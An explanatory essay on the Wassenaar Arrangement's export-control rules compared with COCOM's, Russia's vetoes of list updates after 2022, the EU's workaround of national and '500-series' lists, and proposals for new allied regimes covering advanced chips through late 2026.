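Like Russia, China had been a COCOM target, but the founders did not invite it to join. Clinton administration officials said that the United States and its allies were concerned about Chinese weapons exports to Iran and Pakistan, and that China fell short of the membership criteria in other ways.

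Arms sales to Iran cannot fully explain China's absence, because Russia had made them too. But Russia had promised to end its sales, and European governments had refused to start the arrangement without Russia. As a non-member, China, a major arms exporter, did not even have to report its sales. Russia could also still license sales to China as it chose, although these had worried American critics before COCOM closed.

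### One refused sale under both sets of rules

If Germany refuses to license a sensitive machine tool for a Chinese aircraft factory and an Italian firm then offers the factory an essentially identical one, Wassenaar's rules cover the Italian sale because China is not a member. COCOM's rules also covered such sales, because China was a proscribed country.

Under COCOM, Italy needed the other members' permission, and Germany alone could refuse it.

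Under Wassenaar, if Germany refuses to license the sale of a machine to China, it reports the refusal to the other members within 60 days. Italian officials can read the notice and ask Germany for its reasons, but they do not have to follow its decision. If Italy licenses the sale within three years of the refusal, it must inform all the other members, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60. Germany can protest, though the machine may already be in China. Italy does not have to report an undercut if it waits more than three years or judges that its machine is not "essentially identical".

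| | COCOM | Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 at its close | 33 |
| Targets | Listed communist and former communist states | None named |
| Who decides on a sale | All members, for embargoed items | The exporting government |
| If another member objects | The committee refuses the sale | The sale can go ahead |
| Changing the control lists | Every member must agree | Every member must agree |

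### A veto over new controls

The founders kept COCOM's consensus rule for changing the control lists. Joyner (2003), in *Restructuring the Multilateral Export Control Regime System*, found that all four of the main export control regimes required consensus to amend their lists. Wassenaar members do not have the veto over each other's exports that COCOM members had, but any one government can still block the addition of a new item to the common list.

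If 32 of the 33 members want to control a new technology with military uses but one objects, the technology stays off the list. The 32 can still restrict it under their own laws, but without a shared definition of what to control or a duty to report refusals, and exporters in the remaining country can sell it freely.

The United States wanted members to report deliveries of ground-to-air missiles, but the arrangement required consensus, and Davis acknowledged that other countries' resistance had kept these weapons out. She still defended consensus as a principle Washington had supported from the start. The rule gave Russia the same power over the lists as the United States, and Russia later used it to block new controls.

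## How Wassenaar has worked without an agreed threat, 1996–2026

In September 1996, two months after the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding, only half its members reported their transfers of dual-use goods. Reporting improved in 1997, but critics still dismissed the arrangement as a mere exchange of information.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement shared information and maintained the control lists, but each licensed exports on its own. An early plenary statement recommended sharing information on smuggling routes and buyers to help national authorities reduce illicit arms trafficking. Almost thirty years later, Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* still described the arrangement, fairly, as essentially a forum for exchanging information.

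But the critics overlooked how much depended on the lists. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein wrote in the export-control journal WorldECR (2022) that, until 2022, American allies told Washington their laws let them control little beyond the items on the four main regimes' lists. A government that wanted to restrict a new technology therefore often had to get it onto a regime's list first. Countries outside Wassenaar use its lists too. In *General Debate Statement* (2026), György Molnár, the head of Wassenaar's secretariat, called them "a global standard" and said Wassenaar holds regular talks with 45 non-members. By then it had 42 members, including India, Mexico and South Africa.

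### What Russia blocks and what still passes

After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies imposed controls on exports to Russia and Belarus, which they coordinated outside Wassenaar. In May the European Commission also excluded Russia from the EU's general export licences, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). But Russia remained a member of Wassenaar, so governments trying to keep parts from its arms industry still needed its consent to add anything to their common lists.

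Russia has repeatedly withheld that consent. A law firm's briefing, Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, reports that Russia has vetoed updates since the invasion. The Commission blamed "the behaviour of Russia" for the small number of changes that the regimes agreed in 2024 (the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025)). The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reported only that the lists "were updated and improved" that year.

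The clearest public evidence of what Russia blocked is the EU's control list. When the Commission adds an item that the regimes did not agree on, it numbers the item in a new "500" series. Quantum computers are listed under 4A506, chipmaking equipment under 3B501, and advanced computing chips under 3A501. In its review of 2025, SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* also cites a Russian veto as the reason Wassenaar failed to agree on several additions.

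Russia has reasons both to stay in the arrangement and to block proposals. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) summarizes an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which found that Russia values membership for its international status. Russia also wants to keep the arrangement from being used against it and to veto proposals that could harm its interests, according to the summary. A country under sanctions has little to gain from common controls on chipmaking tools, which would leave it fewer places to buy them.

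Russia also appears to be keeping out new members. Montenegro, a NATO member, began its application about ten years ago and believes it meets every formal condition. A Montenegrin government document blames Russia for the delay, according to *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), a Radio Free Europe report carried in The Geopost. The Russian embassy did not answer the reporters' questions. One member, which the European Commission did not name, has also blocked Albania's entry. The harm to export control is probably small because Montenegro already follows Wassenaar's rules. The delay matters more to Montenegro's application to join the EU, since joining Wassenaar is one of the tasks in that application.

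The members still agree on other matters. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), they updated or clarified entries for lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant. They also revised their advice to companies on complying with export controls. The chair did not mention any failed proposals.

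Most of these changes adjusted existing entries or dropped obsolete ones, so they did Russia little harm and gave exporters in every member state clearer rules. They also suggest that members still find the arrangement worth running. SIPRI found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle it or the other export control bodies. The next plenary, scheduled for Vienna in December 2026, will mark the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary.

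### The way round the veto

In January 2024, American and European officials discussed either excluding Russia from Wassenaar or carrying on without it. This idea became known as "Wassenaar minus one". Excluding Russia was hardly possible because it would have required Russia's own vote. Instead, a growing number of governments began adding the blocked items to their national lists.

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Finland and Sweden did so, but their lists could differ in wording and coverage. The Commission wanted one set of controls for the whole EU. Except for cyber-surveillance goods, however, it could legally amend the EU list only to match commitments that member states had accepted as members of the regimes.

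In January 2024 the Commission suggested that this power might also cover items that some members of a regime had blocked but others supported, as Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* explains. On 23 May 2025, the EU's 27 governments told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated these commitments as sufficient, although Wassenaar had not adopted the items, and has since updated the EU list twice on this basis.

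| | 2025 update | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted or announced | 8 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| In force | 15 November 2025 | 20 November 2026 |
| Chipmaking equipment | Atomic layer deposition, lithography and etching | Molybdenum and ruthenium deposition, extreme ultraviolet lithography and masks, single-wafer cleaning |
| Chips and electronics | Advanced computing chips, including field-programmable logic devices | More advanced computing chips, power switches, rotary encoders |
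| Other additions | Quantum computers, cryogenic cooling systems, peptide synthesisers | Equipment for making silicon carbide fibres, technology for gas turbine compressors |

Both updates also include changes the regimes had agreed on, so Russia did not block everything in the table. The items in the 2026 column come from The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) and *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters from the software company AEB. The United States had already introduced many of the controls in the 2025 update, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025).

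The veto now delays the EU much less than it did at first. Changes that the regimes agreed in 2024 entered EU law only in November 2025, together with the first blocked items. In July 2026 the Commission proposed keeping its power to amend the list for another five years.

More than half of the EU's members, especially those near Russia and Ukraine, have controls that go beyond the EU list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The Commission warned of "an incoherent patchwork" in which a firm could move an item from an EU country that controls it to one that does not, then export it from there. EU law partly addresses this by allowing one member state to require licences for items on another's list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission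 published a new compilation of these lists in July 2026.

Members outside the EU, such as India, South Africa and Türkiye, have no duty to copy the new controls. If Germany blocks the sale to China of a chipmaking tool that only the parallel lists cover, Wassenaar's rules do not require it to tell Japan or South Korea about the refusal. The parallel lists therefore avoid Russia's veto on what to control, but they do not provide the exchange of information for which Wassenaar was founded.

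### The case for a smaller regime

Wolf and Weinstein wanted to go further than parallel lists, and in May 2022 they proposed a new export control regime for a core group of what they called "techno-democracies". They meant it to cover commercial technologies in general, but the same reasoning applies easily to AI chips, which have many civilian uses and a few that worry governments.

Wolf and Weinstein argue that governments cannot control widely used technology through lists alone, because most sales are harmless. Governments also have to restrict sales to particular countries, buyers or uses, and to do that together they must agree on a target. Wolf and Weinstein mainly have China and Russia in mind. They are concerned about China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies and about both governments' military use of Western commercial technology.

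They then argue that Wassenaar cannot provide such agreement. Its founding document rules out targeting any state, and Russia can veto any change. They add that controls by one country alone eventually fail and that informal cooperation may fade once the crisis that produced it has passed. They conclude that the allies need a new body, alongside the existing regimes, with the authority to name countries.

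They suggested that the allies start small, first writing down the controls they had already imposed on Russia and then aligning their rules on sales to military users in countries under arms embargoes, including China. In return, members would face fewer restrictions on trade with one another, and most American controls on re-exports would no longer apply to them.

*Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (Ford 2022) explains why Wassenaar has fared worse than the regimes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Rival powers can still share an interest in keeping those weapons from new countries, but a country has no similar interest in helping its rivals deny it advanced conventional technology. Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, also points out that COCOM could change how it treated a target, as when it relaxed its rules for China in the 1970s and 1980s,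 while China was useful against the Soviet Union. Wassenaar cannot make such adjustments because it has no target country.

Wassenaar has been unable to name a target, but a new body might not be able to agree on one either. Wolf and Weinstein's main evidence that it could was the allied response to Russia, and they conceded that China would be much harder because few cases are as clear as an invasion. Lind and Mastanduno explain that the Soviet Union threatened most of COCOM's members directly and traded little with them, whereas China is a more diffuse threat to America's allies and is central to the world economy. The United States has more at stake in the military competition, while its partners in Europe and East Asia have more trade to lose. COCOM's members quarrelled constantly under better conditions, so Lind and Mastanduno expect an alliance against China to hold only if the controls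 stay narrow, and they doubt that Washington will keep them that way.

The coalition against Russia is also weaker evidence than it seemed in 2022 that a named enemy and a war in Europe can keep allies fully aligned. After a Russian attack in October 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine said that the weapons used contained nearly 103,000 foreign-made components, many from companies in countries that restrict sales to Russia. Such parts often pass through intermediaries in countries like China, Kazakhstan and Türkiye, and Türkiye is a Wassenaar member. SIPRI found that Western governments coordinated their arms embargoes on Russia less closely in 2025 because American policy had changed.

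In *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, James Lewis of CSIS starts from a different requirement. He thinks partners need a shared problem, and that preserving American technological dominance is not one. In his view, Europeans would be more likely to join a regime aimed at China's theft of intellectual property, its trade practices and its coercion of other countries. He would also keep the membership small, since a smaller group is more likely to reach consensus.

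Wassenaar's origins suggest that governments can found an organisation without agreeing on much. Lewis recalls that its founders agreed that export controls needed reform after the Cold War, but the Europeans wanted to shrink them and the Americans wanted to preserve them. The organisation they created could not stop a sale. Lewis also expects governments to refuse the United States the kind of veto that COCOM's members had, so a new regime would probably leave each government to decide on its own exports, as Wassenaar does. The new regime's main advantages over parallel lists would be a common policy towards China, which the allies find hard to agree on, and a duty to share information about refusals.

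Ford's proposal to add smaller groups of like-minded states to the existing regimes may be easier to achieve. It would let some members go further without asking the others to leave or name an enemy. The parallel lists already resemble this arrangement.

### How far the allies agree on chips in late 2026

The American and European lists now overlap on much of the technology for making advanced chips. But governments that agree an item needs a licence can still disagree about who may buy it, and the United States has often tried to decide that for its allies.

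In 2019 and January 2023 the Netherlands cooperated with the United States on restricting sales to China by ASML, the Dutch company that is the leading maker of the lithography machines that print circuits on chips. In October 2023 Washington extended its controls, without Dutch agreement, to two older generations of machines that only ASML made. This increased calls for a common European approach, and the Commission concluded that the lack of one "exposes individual Member States to geopolitical pressures". The EU list may therefore help European governments resist American pressure as well as Russian vetoes. In 2025 the Trump administration was still negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan to stop ASML and the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron from servicing their machines in China.

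The closest thing to a new group of countries focused on chips is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure AI and semiconductor supply chains. Singapore, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands were among the first participants, and ten more countries signed its declaration in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Governments can agree to protect their own supplies without agreeing on which exports to deny China, so the growing membership is weak evidence of a common export policy.

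In November 2026 the United States again acted alone. The Commerce Department's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Singapore had joined Pax Silica less than a year earlier. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they file reports. The department warned that it might impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.
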